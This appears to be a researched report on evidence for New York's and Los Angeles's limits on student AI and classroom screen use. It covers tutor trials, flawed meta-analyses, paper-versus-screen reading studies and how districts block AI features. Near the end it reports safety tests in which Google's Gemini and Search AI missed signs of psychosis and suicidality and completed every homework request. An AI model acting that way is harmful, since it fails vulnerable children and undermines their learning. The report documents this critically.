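The best-known study of AI and writing is much smaller. Kosmyna and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had 55 university students and staff write essays using ChatGPT, a search engine, or no tools. Walker and colleagues report that 83 per cent of the ChatGPT users could not quote from their own essay afterwards, compared with 11 per cent of the others.

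If the groups were about equal, each had around 18 people, so the 83 per cent represents about 15 of them. People can also be expected to remember less of a text they did not write. The result is good evidence that participants offloaded the work, but it does not show that they lost the ability to write an essay. The study included no schoolchildren.

Contractor and Reyes (2026) ran a larger trial with more encouraging results. They asked 211 US undergraduates to learn about an unfamiliar technical topic and write an essay on it, with or without AI. The AI group knew more about the topic immediately afterward and a week later. Students who had mainly used AI to draft their text wrote better essays with it, but lost that advantage when they later wrote an essay without AI. Gains lasted better among those who had used it for explanations. However, students chose how to use the AI, and those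 who asked for explanations may have been more interested in the topic to begin with.

A Brazilian trial by Barcaui (2025) had the longest gap between study and test. In it, 85 business undergraduates prepared a presentation with either ChatGPT or traditional resources. The ChatGPT group did worse on a surprise test 45 days later. That group had also spent only 3.2 hours preparing, compared with 5.8 hours for the other group, so its lower scores may simply reflect less time spent on the subject. The explanation makes little difference to a teacher, because saving time is a large part of ChatGPT's appeal.

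### What happened to ordinary maths practice

Rismanchian and colleagues studied what happened when students could use any chatbot they liked, rather than a tool chosen by researchers for an experiment. They analysed 3.2 million records from ALEKS, a maths practice program used from fifth grade to college, before and after the release of ChatGPT.

The researchers compared problems written in words and symbols, which students can easily paste into a chatbot, with problems that require work on a graph, which were harder to enter. If students had become worse at maths for some other reason, such as school closures in the pandemic, results on both types should have fallen. After ChatGPT's release, older students working unsupervised spent less time on the text problems than on the graph problems. In supervised tests, the odds of a correct answer on text problems also fell by about 25 per cent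 relative to graph problems. For example, if 80 per cent of students would otherwise have answered correctly (odds of four to one), a fall of that size would reduce the share to 75 per cent (three to one).

The researchers could not see who had used AI, and their working paper has not been peer reviewed, but it is some of the best evidence of what students do with AI when nobody has designed the experience for them. Rismanchian told FutureEd, a think tank at Georgetown University, that the same "cognitive surrender" might be happening in writing and science. In an NPR/Ipsos poll reported in Axios' *AI backlash comes to the classroom*, 55 per cent of teachers said students mostly used AI as a shortcut to avoid work.

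Much of this practice presumably took place at home, largely beyond the reach of either city's rules.

### Trials with children under 14

New York's moratorium covers children up to eighth grade. The following studies from the Stanford reviews tested a student-facing tool mainly in sixth to eighth grade, though the German trial also included ninth-graders.

| Tool and place | Students | Compared with | Result |
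|---|---|---|---|
| AI tutor added to a maths practice program, US | 6,997 in grades 6–8 | Same program without the tutor; randomised | Fewer questions completed; no overall gain on a later test |
| Gemini Guided Learning, Sierra Leone | 1,423 in grades 7–8 | Usual maths lessons; randomised | Effect size of 0.258 in maths |
| Coursemojo, Tennessee | 2,045 in grade 6 | Usual English lessons; not randomised | About 8 points higher on the state test |
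| Coursemojo, Texas | 2,771 in grade 6 | Usual English lessons; not randomised | 10.5 points higher on the state test; no clear difference on another |
| GPT-4o chatbot with added study prompts, Germany | 241 in grades 7–9 | Standard ChatGPT; randomised | No clear difference in knowledge or effort |

The US maths trial, by Oreopoulos and colleagues (2026), is the largest and the closest to New York's situation. The AI tutor offered hints and explanations while students practised in 20 schools. Reading them took time, so students got through fewer questions, and on average they learned no more. The tutor helped only when students had to answer three questions correctly in a row before moving on, and then only on one item they had practised. This rule may have made the hints worth reading, since a student who guessed would stay stuck. The trial gives little support to the fear that any AI tutor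 will harm a 12-year-old's maths, or to the case for schools buying one.

In Sierra Leone, teachers used Google's Gemini Guided Learning in half of their maths lessons for eight weeks. The trial found an effect of 0.258 standard deviations, enough to move an average student ahead of about 60 per cent of the comparison group, which is a good result for such a short programme. But the lessons also differed from normal ones in that students worked in pairs on objectives set by the teacher and then discussed the work as a class, which might have helped without any AI. Students who were already good at maths gained more. Google also helped run the trial.

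Coursemojo asks students questions about what they are reading in English class and gives feedback on their written answers. Its results are promising because they come from ordinary US schools and state tests. Without random assignment, though, the schools that used it might have improved anyway. In Tennessee, students who used it more often also scored higher, but diligent students tend to finish more exercises and do better on tests. In Texas, the gain on the state test did not show up on a second test, MAP.

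Every group in the German trial had a chatbot. The trial therefore shows that the added prompts did not help, but it does not show whether the students would have learned more without a chatbot.

The Stanford reviews include almost no research on student-facing tools below sixth grade. The ALEKS analysis includes fifth-graders, but none of the 42 papers covers younger children. According to Overdeck Family Foundation's *Lessons That Are Shaping Our 2026 Learning Agenda*, the evidence on elementary and middle school students was "far less conclusive" than the evidence on administrative uses. One study found that primary school students did better on word problems with a tutoring system built on ChatGPT. *An ODeL-based teacher professional development framework for teacher-facilitated human–AI collaboration*, a 2026 paper on primary maths, calls that study promising but too little to generalise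 from.

The same paper argues that young children may be especially likely to trust a wrong answer because they are still learning to monitor their own understanding. This is a reasonable argument for caution, but it comes from research on child development, not from trials of chatbots. No good experiment has yet shown whether the moratorium protects second graders from harm or deprives them of some help with reading.

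### AI tutors, alone and with people

Kestin and colleagues got unusually favourable results when they tested an AI tutor in a popular Harvard physics course in 2023. *The Path to Conversational AI Tutors* (2026) notes that they had put detailed course material into the tutor's instructions. Students who used it reported more engagement and did better on a test than those who learned from a professor, according to a New Yorker article quoted by Schmidt (2025). The trial shows that a carefully built tutor can teach well, but Harvard physics students are adults with strong study skills, so their results are a poor guide to what a sixth-grader would do with the same software.

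For school students, some of the better results come from AI that works with a person. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) describes a trial in May and June 2025 with 165 students aged 13 to 15 on Eedi, an online maths platform that many UK secondary schools use. The trial randomly assigned students to get either a pre-written hint or a live chat, and randomly assigned each chat to either a human tutor or LearnLM, a Google model adapted for teaching. Students tutored by LearnLM did at least as well as those with a human tutor, and better when they moved on to new topics. However, a human tutor checked every LearnLM message before the student saw it, so the trial did not test LearnLM without supervision.

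In another approach, only the tutor uses the AI. Tutor CoPilot suggests questions and explanations to human tutors while they teach online. Wang and colleagues (2025) tested it with 900 tutors and 1,800 US students. With Tutor CoPilot, 66 per cent of students passed the test at the end of a lesson, compared with 62 per cent without it. The gain was about nine percentage points for students of the lowest-rated tutors. End-of-year exam results did not clearly improve, according to *LLM Support for Tutors*, although two months of tutoring may have been too short to affect them.

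Stanford's AI Hub for Education, which published both evidence reviews, also examined studies of AI tutoring with the university's National Student Support Accelerator. *Schools Ban AI For Students While Teachers Get It Free* reports that they found the strongest results where AI supported human tutors. A recurring problem was that students ignored the software. In two randomised trials, 40 to 47 per cent of students never used it, and the rest averaged two to five minutes a week. Such trials can show that handing out an AI tutor achieves little, but they provide hardly any evidence of its effect on students who use it properly.

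In a trial published in September 2026, an AI tutor raised marks for written answers in GCSE science, the exams students in England take at about 16. The comparison group revised as usual. Medly, the company behind the tutor, paid for the evaluation, and participating teachers entered the test scores themselves. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) notes that some students dropped out and the follow-up was short, and recommends repeating the trial.

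### Amira and the New York pilot tools

None of the 52 papers in the Stanford reviews is listed as a trial of Quill, Edia, Brisk Teaching, Playlab or Intel AI-Ready Schools, the five programmes in New York's high school pilots. The closest US evidence comes from younger students, in grades where the city has banned AI. Edia's step-by-step maths coaching resembles the tutor that made no overall difference in the trial by Oreopoulos and colleagues. Quill's exercises on reading and using evidence are more like Coursemojo, which had better results.

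Amira, the reading program that New York campaigners criticised for recording children's voices, is not in the reviews either. In an October 2026 opinion piece, *Will Kids Pay the Price for AI Panic?*, Casap defends its use in New Mexico, where schools use it to find children who need help with reading. Schools would also want to know whether practising with Amira makes those children better readers, which a test of how accurately it identifies them would not show.

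### When only the teacher uses AI

Both cities let teachers keep using AI, and Sungu and colleagues (2026) found that teachers' use of AI can affect students. Their study covered 193 teachers at a private school chain in Turkey and the teachers' 2,816 students in grades 5 to 12. In spring 2025, the researchers gave some of the teachers a GPT-4o chatbot, while the others taught as usual. Sungu had also worked on the earlier Turkish trial.

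Students whose teachers had the chatbot became less motivated and less confident, although nobody had told them about it. Their average exam scores did not change, but scores fell for students whose teachers' classes had previously done worse than average. Most teachers used the chatbot to produce materials and handed them out with few changes. Sungu told FutureEd that the teachers seemed to be using AI to replace their own work rather than improve it.

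An earlier trial in England had more positive results. Roy and colleagues (2024) gave science teachers of 11- to 13-year-olds access to ChatGPT and a guide to using it. The teachers saved 25 minutes a week on preparation, and the researchers found no decline in the quality of their lesson plans. Unlike Sungu and colleagues, however, the researchers did not measure the students, and a plan that seems good can still lead to a dull lesson. Under New York's policy, teachers remain responsible for the accuracy of AI-drafted materials. The Turkish results suggest that they should also check whether the materials suit their class.

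### Why the most positive reviews are unreliable

Many summaries of research on AI in education are far more favourable than the Stanford reviews. They are often meta-analyses, which combine the results of separate studies into one average effect. Barshay (2026), in *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings*, reports that all 39 meta-analyses of AI in education found substantial benefits. *Meta-Analyses of Artificial Intelligence in K–12 Education*, a conference paper covering 25 meta-analyses, also concludes that AI improves students' results.

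Patrick O'Neill, who teaches at a community college in Indiana, checked 14 of the 39 meta-analyses and found serious errors in all of them. Some of the underlying studies did not isolate the effect of AI. In one, nursing students who studied for three hours a week with an instructor and AI did better than students who had no study sessions. Some of the meta-analyses cited papers on generative AI that were supposedly published before the technology was available to the public. Other researchers had already cited the 14 meta-analyses more than 3,000 times. Sawchuk (2026) reported the criticism in *The Research on AI in Education Is a Mess*, published in Education Week in November.

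Another problem is publication bias, which arises when studies that find a benefit are more likely to be published than those that find none. O'Neill found that journals specifically asked for research on AI's benefits in two-thirds of their calls for papers on AI in education. Averaging more of these studies makes the inflated result look more certain without correcting the bias.

To estimate how much difference this makes, František Bartoš and colleagues re-analysed 1,840 effect sizes from 67 meta-analyses for *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Learning*. After they adjusted for publication bias, the average effect fell to 0.196, about a third of its original size. The true average could plausibly be anywhere from zero to 0.323. On the maths test described earlier, an effect of 0.196 is about three marks.

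Even that average is of little use to a school. Bartoš and colleagues calculated that a new study could plausibly find an effect anywhere from −1.521 to 1.908, or from 23 marks lost to 29 marks gained on the same test. Beth Tipton, an expert on meta-analysis at Northwestern University, compared the exercise to asking whether maths education works. The answer depends on how it is taught, and "AI" covers everything from a practice program with a few hints to unlimited access to a chatbot.

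In May 2025, Wang and Fan published one of the most widely shared meta-analyses, which claimed that ChatGPT had large benefits for students. The journal, which is from the publisher of *Nature*, retracted the paper almost a year later, after two Norwegian scholars complained. Lawson and colleagues separately examined the studies behind it and another meta-analysis of ChatGPT. In most of those studies, the students with ChatGPT and those without had not received comparable teaching, so it was impossible to tell whether the chatbot or the teaching had caused the difference in results.

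The Stanford researchers are more selective. For their November update, they found 201 studies that compared groups, 32 of which met their standard. They describe the results individually instead of averaging them. They rely heavily on preprints, which other experts have not yet reviewed, and may miss work published only in journals. Kestin's Harvard trial, for instance, is not on their list.

Ben Williamson, an education researcher, worries that technology companies will fill the gap left by poor academic work. In Code Acts in Education's *The Problem With Evidence Production on AI in Education*, he predicts that they will become the main source of trusted evidence, and he mentions Google's trials in Sierra Leone and the UK. Mayor Mamdani's complaint about company-sponsored studies therefore has some merit. Still, a well-run randomised trial, even if a company sponsors it, is better evidence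 than an independent study that compares AI lessons with no lessons. The more useful safeguard is for someone without a financial interest to repeat the trial.

### Harvard's 5,000 papers

In November 2026 the Harvard Graduate School of Education released an online guide for parents and teachers on how AI might affect learners of different ages. *Harvard Taps 5,000 Studies to Show How AI Helps or Hinders Learning* (Langreo, 2026) brought the guide wide attention. The headline could make readers think that Harvard had found 5,000 studies of AI.

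Compass Collaborative's *AI Guidance by Age* covers ten areas of development, such as numeracy and relationships, in eight age groups from birth to 40. It draws on a library of more than 5,000 papers, which combines early research on AI with work in psychology, neuroscience and the science of learning. For each area and age group, researchers start from what is known about development at that age and reason about how AI might help or get in the way. The team calls each entry "a hypothesis, not a firm finding". AI software summarised the papers, and people wrote and checked the guidance.

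This approach suits the youngest children best, because so few trials exist. The team expects that settled evidence could take a decade or more, and kindergarten teachers need advice before then. But the guide is not independent confirmation that a ban is right for a certain grade, because it relies on the same kind of reasoning about child development that New York's officials used, though with much more care and many more references.

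### How old were the AI models?

Most of these results come from models that companies have since replaced. The English note-taking trial used GPT-3.5 and the Turkish trial used GPT-4. Several later trials, including those with German students and Turkish teachers, used GPT-4o. GPT-5 is the newest OpenAI model named in the Stanford reviews' summaries. *Artificial Intelligence in K–12 Schools* warns that a tool may have changed by the time researchers publish their findings.

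Students may not learn more with better AI models. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis of studies with university students, found no clear difference between results with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. This is weak evidence, because the meta-analysis compares only old models and is the type of research that O'Neill and Bartoš criticise.

The harm in the Turkish trial came from students copying solutions. A more capable chatbot gets more solutions right, which makes copying more tempting, so the finding probably still applies to teenagers with unrestricted access. The disappointing results for AI tutors are more likely to be out of date. A newer model might recognise a seventh-grader's mistake more reliably and explain it in fewer words, which could reduce the delay that Oreopoulos and colleagues found. Testing this would require repeating the trial,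 which neither New York's middle schools nor any school in Los Angeles can do on district devices during 2026–27.

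## What is known about screens in class for young children?

New York and Los Angeles also limited ordinary screen use, including software without AI. No study seems to compare 20 minutes of classroom screen time a day with 30 or 45, or a ban through first grade with one through second. The best experiments with young children compare books on paper with books on screens. In schools, children understood stories better on paper, but the results depended heavily on the design of the digital book and on whether an adult helped.

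Arguments about school screens often combine three questions: how screen use at home affects children, whether devices help with teaching, and how much they distract a class. A seven-year-old who watches videos for four hours after school and one who types a paragraph in class are both having "screen time", but research on watching videos at home provides little evidence about the effects of typing in class.

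### Screen use at home

The April resolution in Los Angeles drew on research about children aged 8 to 11. Those with high screen time had lower cognitive scores and a greater risk of obesity, according to the Washington Examiner's *Los Angeles schools take the lead in issuing classroom screen time limits*. The children studied were older than the preschoolers, kindergartners and first-graders whom the board banned from using district devices in class.

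Much of the research on screen time is about entertainment. In Scientific American's *Should schools limit kids' screen time?*, Elizabeth Keren-Kolb, an education researcher at the University of Michigan, says "excessive use" in most of these studies means more than five or six hours of passive viewing. She adds that the studies of school achievement linked it to television and video games, but not to total screen time.

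*Surgeon General’s Warning on the Harms of Screen Use* (2026), an advisory from the US Department of Health and Human Services, links more screen time in younger children to weaker language skills and to problems with attention and behaviour. It acknowledges that most of the evidence is observational, meaning researchers recorded what families were already doing. Children who watch more television may also sleep less or have parents who work longer hours, and either could affect how they do at school. The advisory also mentions early evidence that cutting young children's screen time may help their development and sleep, especially when parents take part. This evidence gives families a reason to try cutting screen time, but it does not show what happens when a school takes away a reading program.

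### Books on paper and on screens

*A Comparison of Children's Reading on Paper Versus Screen* (Furenes, Kucirkova and Bus, 2021) combined 39 studies covering 1,812 children aged 1 to 8, mostly four- and five-year-olds. Unlike most research on home screen use, these studies were experiments. Researchers usually assigned children randomly to a paper or digital book, or gave every child both, then tested how well they understood the story or learned new words. The table gives effect sizes for understanding the story, and a negative number means children did better with paper.

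| Comparison | Studies | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| All digital books and paper books | 26 | −0.07 (no clear difference) |
| Studies in schools | 9 | −0.28 |
| Studies at home | 5 | 0.08 (no clear difference) |
| Digital books with little added except a recorded voice or highlighted text | 10 | −0.22 |
| Digital books with additions that help explain the story | 8 | 0.17 |
| Enhanced digital book alone, paper book with an adult's help | 7 | −0.22 |

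Paper's advantage in schools would be about four marks on a test with a standard deviation of 15 marks. Schools are the setting closest to a kindergarten class, but the school and home results come from different studies, which may have used different books or included different kinds of families. Paper also had an advantage in studies that included poorer families, but not in studies of mainly better-off families.

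Furenes and colleagues suggest that digital books were least useful in group reading sessions, which were common in the school studies. New York forbids only individual screen use, so a teacher may still use a screen with a group of first-graders. The ban therefore does not cover the kind of session in which digital books seem to have been least useful.

The design of a digital book matters because young children have little attention to spare. Tapping, swiping and games unrelated to the plot take up some of it, while pictures that move in time with the narration can help a child follow what is happening. Children learned new words from built-in dictionaries, but the dictionaries did not help them understand the story.

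Children who read a paper book with an adult understood more than those who used an enhanced digital book alone. When adults gave the same help with both, children understood more from digital books with good story-related additions, by 0.20 in five studies. These results support reading with children more than they support banning tablets. The experiments were short, so they cannot show how a year of daily tablet use affects a child's reading.

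*Don't throw away your printed books*, by Delgado, Vargas and colleagues, combined 54 studies with 171,055 readers, from elementary school pupils to working adults. The digital texts closely resembled the printed ones, with no links or animations. Readers understood the paper versions better, by 0.21 standard deviations, or about three marks on the same test. The gap was wider when reading time was limited. It appeared with informational texts but not in studies that used only stories.

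New York's screen limits exempt approved e-books, and Los Angeles's exempt virtual textbooks. But the evidence for paper over screens is stronger for reading a fifth-grade science chapter than for much of what the limits restrict.

### Device time and test scores

Studies of ordinary classrooms are much larger, but they show only correlations. The American Academy of Pediatrics' *Guidance for Schools on Educational Technology* describes an analysis of reading scores from a 2017 national test taken by 149,400 fourth-graders and 144,900 eighth-graders. Students who spent more time on devices in language arts classes had lower reading scores, especially in fourth grade. Scores were higher where teachers used devices for reading projects and lower where they used them to practise vocabulary or fluency. One possible reason is that teachers give more computer drills to children who are already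 struggling to read.

The best-known international figures come from PISA, a test of 15-year-olds run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. In the 2025 round, students reported using devices at school for an average of 1.7 hours a day for learning and 1.1 hours for leisure. The OECD's *Student school life and beyond* reports that students who used devices for learning at school for up to five hours a day scored higher in science than those who used them for longer or not at all. Scores were lower among students who used devices for leisure at school for more than an hour a day. The OECD took account of family background, but notes that students who never use devices may attend schools that are short of them.

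Science was the main subject of PISA 2025, so the OECD compared device time with science scores. Its evidence on maths comes from the 2022 round, in which students who spent more than four hours on digital leisure outside school scored lower. Moderate users did better than both heavy users and those who used no devices for leisure.

Maths scores have also fallen as computers have become more common in schools, dropping 22 points across OECD countries between 2015 and 2025, according to the OECD's *PISA 2025 Results*. Australia's education minister, Jason Clare, blamed devices for his country's results, but a researcher quoted in EducationHQ's *PISA 2025* pointed out that PISA cannot establish cause and effect. The pandemic also makes the decline hard to interpret.

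Both cities' limits are far below five hours a day, and even Los Angeles high school students are allowed an average of no more than two. The PISA results are therefore not a reason to choose limits this low, and results for 15-year-olds are also a poor guide to what suits a second-grader.

### Do laptops and tablets raise achievement?

Handing out devices seems to do little by itself. In the 2025 PISA data, the number of computers per student made no difference to science scores on average. Education Next's *Logged In, Tuned Out*, a critical review of school technology, found few rigorous studies in US classrooms since the pandemic. Most of the gains in those studies came from particular programs, such as a maths practice tool that improved third-graders' skills. The review also cites research linking heavier device use to wider achievement gaps between children in kindergarten to third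 grade, but this too is a correlation.

Other reviews are more favourable. The American Academy of Pediatrics cites a UNESCO report that found small to medium benefits from educational technology around the world, partly because it helped disabled children take part and kept lessons going in emergencies. The report also found that intensive use harmed performance.

The Los Angeles district's research office also said that a device does little without adult supervision, LAist reported. It warned that "unrestricted take-home devices raise equity concerns" because families differ in how much supervision they can provide. This supports the board's decision to make parents opt in before a child takes a laptop home. It is weaker support for the classroom limits, since a class already has an adult in the room.

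If a maths tool helps third-graders, it makes sense to keep it and drop the tools that don't help. Los Angeles instead allows third-graders 20 minutes of screen time a day, regardless of the program's quality.

### Distraction in class

The evidence on distraction is more consistent, though it too comes mainly from teenagers. In the 2025 PISA round, 28 per cent of students said devices distracted their classmates in most or all science lessons. Students who reported this had lower science scores in 59 of the 82 education systems with data, and students reported more distraction in classes that used devices more often. In Japan and Korea, fewer than 10 per cent reported frequent distraction, so a country can have computers in class without widespread distraction.

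Education Next cites a national survey of US educators in which 56 per cent called off-task behaviour on laptops, tablets and desktops a major source of distraction.

School phone rules are associated with only slightly less distraction in lessons. Among PISA students whose schools banned phones, 27 per cent reported frequent distraction, compared with 32 per cent in schools with neither a ban nor guidelines for using devices in each subject. In most countries, students in schools with such rules had similar or lower science scores. Schools with more distraction or weaker results may have been more likely to adopt the rules, so these comparisons do not show that the rules failed.

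In one experiment cited by Furenes and colleagues, three- and four-year-olds looked away less often from a digital book than from a paper one. But a child can stare at a tablet because of a game unrelated to the story. The Los Angeles rule that blocks unapproved games and YouTube addresses this better than a time limit, since a child can spend all 20 minutes playing.

### What doctors and the Surgeon General's office advise

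The American Academy of Pediatrics, an organisation of 67,000 doctors, replaced its guidance on children's media use in January 2026. In the new policy statement, *Digital Ecosystems, Children, and Adolescents*, Munzer, Parga-Belinkie and Milkovich (2026) argue that the issue of children's media use cannot be reduced to children's behaviour or "screen limits alone". They also consider how companies design their products and what alternatives families have, such as libraries and childcare.

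*New AAP ‘Screen Time’ Recommendations Focus Less on Screens* (Coffey, 2026) reports that the American Academy of Pediatrics' statement sets no daily limit. The academy instead advises families to consider the individual child, the content, whether the child relies on screens to calm down, what screens crowd out, and how the family talks about them. For schools, the academy's summary (American Academy of Pediatrics, 2026) recommends considering evidence-based phone policies. Libby Milkovich, who helped write the statement, told Coffey that she hoped to look more closely at screen time in schools in the next version.

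New York lists the academy's statement as a resource for families, and Cori Cross, who co-authored the academy's policy, advised on the Los Angeles resolution. Scientific American reports that the policy recommends setting limits, especially for younger children. However, neither city could have taken its number of minutes from the policy.

In a May 2026 advisory, the Surgeon General's office gives screen-time limits for families but no maximum for classroom use. It suggests no screen time for children under 18 months, less than an hour a day for those under six, and two hours a day from six to 18. For schools, it recommends physical textbooks, work on paper whenever possible, and devices in a computer lab. It also calls for phone bans that last the whole school day, with exceptions for disabled students and medical needs. The office asks researchers for long-term studies of technology in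 class.

*Surgeon General Issues Advisory on Screen Time* (2026), from AASA, the school superintendents' association, points out that the advisory has no legal force and that the country had no confirmed surgeon general when it came out. The advisory was too late to influence the April resolution in Los Angeles, but the board could have considered it before setting the limits in June. The board's ban for the youngest children and its preference for shared laptop carts fit the advice about paper and computer labs reasonably well.

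### The argument over counting minutes

Researchers support the concern of Los Angeles board member Rocío Rivas that schools would audit minutes instead of learning. On 3 September 2026, the day after the two cities' announcements, the American Psychological Association published a report opposing outright bans and arbitrary time limits. The report found that what an app replaces, such as time with a teacher, matters more than how long a child uses it. Nicole Barnes, who leads the association's work on education, said in Chalkbeat's *American Psychological Association calls for higher ed tech standards, not screen bans* (2026) that a ban is much easier for a district than "actually vetting to make sure that learning is happening".

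The association says in its report that badges, tokens and flashing lights harm learning, and it wants schools to demand independent evidence that a product works. To check understanding, Barnes suggests closing the app and asking the student to explain the idea or solve a new problem.

Rebecca Silverman, an education researcher at Stanford, called the Los Angeles policy "a blunt way to address a problem". Keren-Kolb expected it to give teachers more to manage. The district had already told students to spend about 90 minutes a week on the i-Ready program. If that instruction stays in place, a third-grader limited to 100 minutes a week will spend most of that time on the repetitive exercises that parents complained about and have about ten minutes left for everything else, including class projects.

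The main argument for a limit is that schools can apply it now, while vetting hundreds of products takes years. New York's review process does not yet check whether a tool helps children learn. Nick Melvoin, who sponsored the Los Angeles limits, told PBS that the aim was to stop technology from being "the default", not to punish anyone. US students average 98 minutes a day on screens at school, according to Education Next, so a limit of 20 or 45 minutes forces most schools to decide which uses to keep.

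That is a reasonable case for some limit, particularly for young children, who have much to gain from talking with a teacher and handling real objects. It does not show that 20 minutes is safe or that 40 is harmful. The rule is also more complicated than it looks, because teachers have to know which activities count toward the limit. When the school year began, NPR reported that Los Angeles teachers were still trying to work out which ones were exempt.

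## Can a school district block generative AI?

A district can block ChatGPT and most other chatbots on the devices and accounts it manages. It has more trouble blocking AI built into software that schools already use, and it has very little control over what students do on their own phones.

The hardest case so far is Google's search engine, which now puts AI-written summaries above its links. By December 2026, the New York and Los Angeles school districts were both hiding these summaries from students, but Google was planning to make schools choose between search with AI and no Google search.

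### How a district blocks AI

Both cities first blocked ChatGPT with web filters. When a student tries to open a page, the filter looks up the page's address in a list that sorts websites into categories. If the district has blocked the site's category, the student sees a notice instead of the page. A filter on a school's network works only in the building, while one installed on a laptop keeps working when the student takes the laptop home. The company that makes the filter has to keep adding new sites to the list, so a newly released chatbot may get through.

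Filtering by address works badly when AI shares a page with something students need. Google's AI Overviews, which are summaries, appear on the same page as the ordinary results, so blocking the page would remove both. To hide only the summary, a district needs a program that changes the page in the student's browser. Fairfax County, Virginia, has developed plug-ins for this, according to ABC News' *As Google threatens to cut schools' search access, Los Angeles blocks AI* (2026). Such plug-ins usually depend on how the page is built, so a district may have to repair them whenever Google changes the design.

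Administrators can also turn services on or off for the accounts they manage, either for everyone or for chosen groups, according to Google's *Turn Search and Assistant on or off for users*. A district could turn on an AI tool for a high school pilot class, for example, and leave it off for seventh-graders. But turning off a service for an account does not always block the website. According to the same help page, users can still see AI Overviews when their administrator has turned off the Search service, much as if they had signed out.

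Many products have further settings, and companies keep adding more. In November Google was due to start introducing settings for search history and personalised recommendations in school accounts. Administrators can turn off the recommendations for students under 18, but this does not stop Google from saving students' searches and the AI's responses to them. To stop that, administrators also have to turn off the Search service, according to Google's *History and Personalization in Search services for Workspace for Education users*. Students can also turn off their own history.

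If a product has no suitable setting, the district has to negotiate with the company. It can refuse to sign or renew a contract unless the company removes the AI, and it can require the company to ask permission before adding any. A company will concede more if the district could easily do without its product, and a vocabulary app is easier to replace than the system a school uses for laptops, email, documents and homework.

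### What a district cannot control

A district's filters and controls do not apply to a student's own phone or a family computer, except perhaps when the student signs in with a school account. Michael Martin, principal of Plymouth High School in Ohio, said nearly all of his students already had access to Google's Gemini chatbot on their smartphones. Jiang (2026), in *Schools Caught Flat-Footed After Google Makes Gemini Chatbot Available to All Students*, also reports that the version of ChatGPT for teenagers, released in August, runs on personal accounts, so school administrators cannot turn it off.

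Generative AI is also built into tools that schools did not buy for their AI. Klein (2026), in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything*, cites Canva and PowerPoint, which have features that help students with images and slide layouts. Some translation and text-to-speech apps also use generative AI. Victor Lee, who studies AI in education at Stanford University, told Klein that even the predictive text that finishes an email may now come from a generative model.

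Blocking all generative AI would take away tools that some English learners and disabled students need. New York's exceptions allow for these students, but they do not help a sixth-grade teacher whose slide program has started to offer AI-made pictures. Lee expects many "weird, unexpected edge cases" like this, in which a teacher, student or parent asks about a tool that the policy does not name.

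Students can also encounter AI-written text on ordinary websites, such as an article about volcanoes that a chatbot wrote, with or without a label. A filter that works by web address can block or allow the whole site, but it cannot remove only the AI-written paragraphs.

Lee thinks districts that announce a ban on generative AI probably mean chatbots and tools that write a student's essay or solve a maths problem. Such a ban is more practical than removing all generative AI, and narrower than New York's rule, which forbids any software with student-facing generative AI through eighth grade.

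### New York's 38 products

New York planned to turn off the generative AI in roughly 38 products or drop them. *New York, Los Angeles Restrict Student AI Use. Will Other Districts Follow?* (Klein, 2026) reports that an official at the 2 September press conference said these included Amira Learning, the reading program that campaigners had criticised, and products from the education company HMH. Critics complained that the district had not said which programs would lose their AI and which would be dropped. The names of all the flagged products did not come out until late October.

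Schools may therefore still be using a product on the list. A company that added a chatbot to existing exercises can probably remove the chatbot and keep the exercises, but a program in which the chatbot does most of the teaching would have little left without it.

Schools that lose a program altogether can go back to books and worksheets, make more use of software they already have, or buy a replacement. Buying a replacement may take a while, because the new product has to pass the city's privacy review and extra purchasing checks. Dropped programs could also return. Mayor Mamdani said the city would work with companies that did not yet meet its standards, and that the standards had to be public.

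The district also has to keep the AI off. Companies update their software during the school year, and an update can add a feature that nobody at the district has reviewed. In August, a few weeks before the two cities announced their limits, Google showed how quickly this can happen.

### Gemini in Google Classroom

Teachers use Google Classroom to set, collect and mark assignments. Google says more than 150 million students and teachers use it worldwide. Until August 2026, its Gemini features were on by default only for students aged 18 and over. Google then opened them to students of every age.

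A new tab lets students turn a teacher's materials into flashcards, practice quizzes and study guides. They can also ask Gemini to help with maths and writing assignments or to generate images. Google told administrators that the tab is on by default for students of all ages but stays off in schools that had already turned it off for students. Jiang reports that the tab is available only in districts that had already given students access to the Gemini app or to Gemini Notebook, a related study tool.

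Google therefore did not override districts that had blocked Gemini. The change affected districts that had allowed Gemini in some form, perhaps only for older students, and had not expected it to appear in Classroom for younger students.

Google had announced the plan in a blog post in June and said this gave schools time to prepare. It also said administrators could turn Gemini off at any time. But some schools had missed the announcement. Martin learned of the change from a news story. Robbie Torney, who heads AI assessments at the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, writes in *What to know about Google turning on Gemini for schools* that several administrators told the New York Times they found out only afterwards. He argues that Google's approach "defaults to adoption, rather than permission".

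Justin Reich, who studies education technology at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Jiang that schools normally have time to weigh a new product's benefits and drawbacks before students get it. This time they had to decide almost at once. Tammy Wincup, who runs the school internet safety company Securly, compared the work to "whack-a-mole" because administrators have to find each of the several places where Gemini appears. Her company sells services for this kind of problem, but the number of separate Google settings supports her point.

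Microsoft's chatbot, Copilot, is off by default in elementary and secondary student accounts, and administrators can turn it on only for students who are at least 13. A district that never checks its settings will therefore keep Copilot off for its students, but in August it could have given them access to Gemini. Anthropic does not allow minors to use its chatbot, Claude, and offers its classroom product only to teachers.

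### How Google's AI did in safety tests

Torney's institute tested the school version of Gemini in January 2026 and rated it "High Risk". The chatbot responded the same way to a sixth-grader and a high school senior. Its Guided Learning mode was meant to lead students through a problem step by step, but they could easily leave it and have Gemini write a full essay. In tests on 13 mental health topics, Gemini missed signs of psychosis, mania and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), and sometimes described symptoms as strengths. Torney adds that once a school turns Gemini on, administrators cannot stop students from talking to it about personal or emotional problems, which makes Gemini hard to reconcile with New York's ban on companion chatbots.

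The institute gave the AI in Google Search its worst rating, "Unacceptable Risk". It tested AI Overviews and AI Mode, which lets users ask a chatbot questions instead of reading a list of links. The two features completed all 180 homework assignments that testers gave them. They also failed in all five categories of severe harm, for example by missing signs that a user might be suicidal.

The AI completed all 180 requests, so it is unlikely to refuse such requests often. If it refused one in 50 on average, the chance of it completing all 180 would be less than 3 per cent. The tests did not measure how often students ask for finished homework, or whether they learn less when they do. But about three-quarters of American teenagers and tweens use or interact with the summaries, according to a Common Sense Media survey cited in LA School Report's *New AI ‘Ultimatum’ Sparks Concern Over Google’s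 Power in California Schools*.

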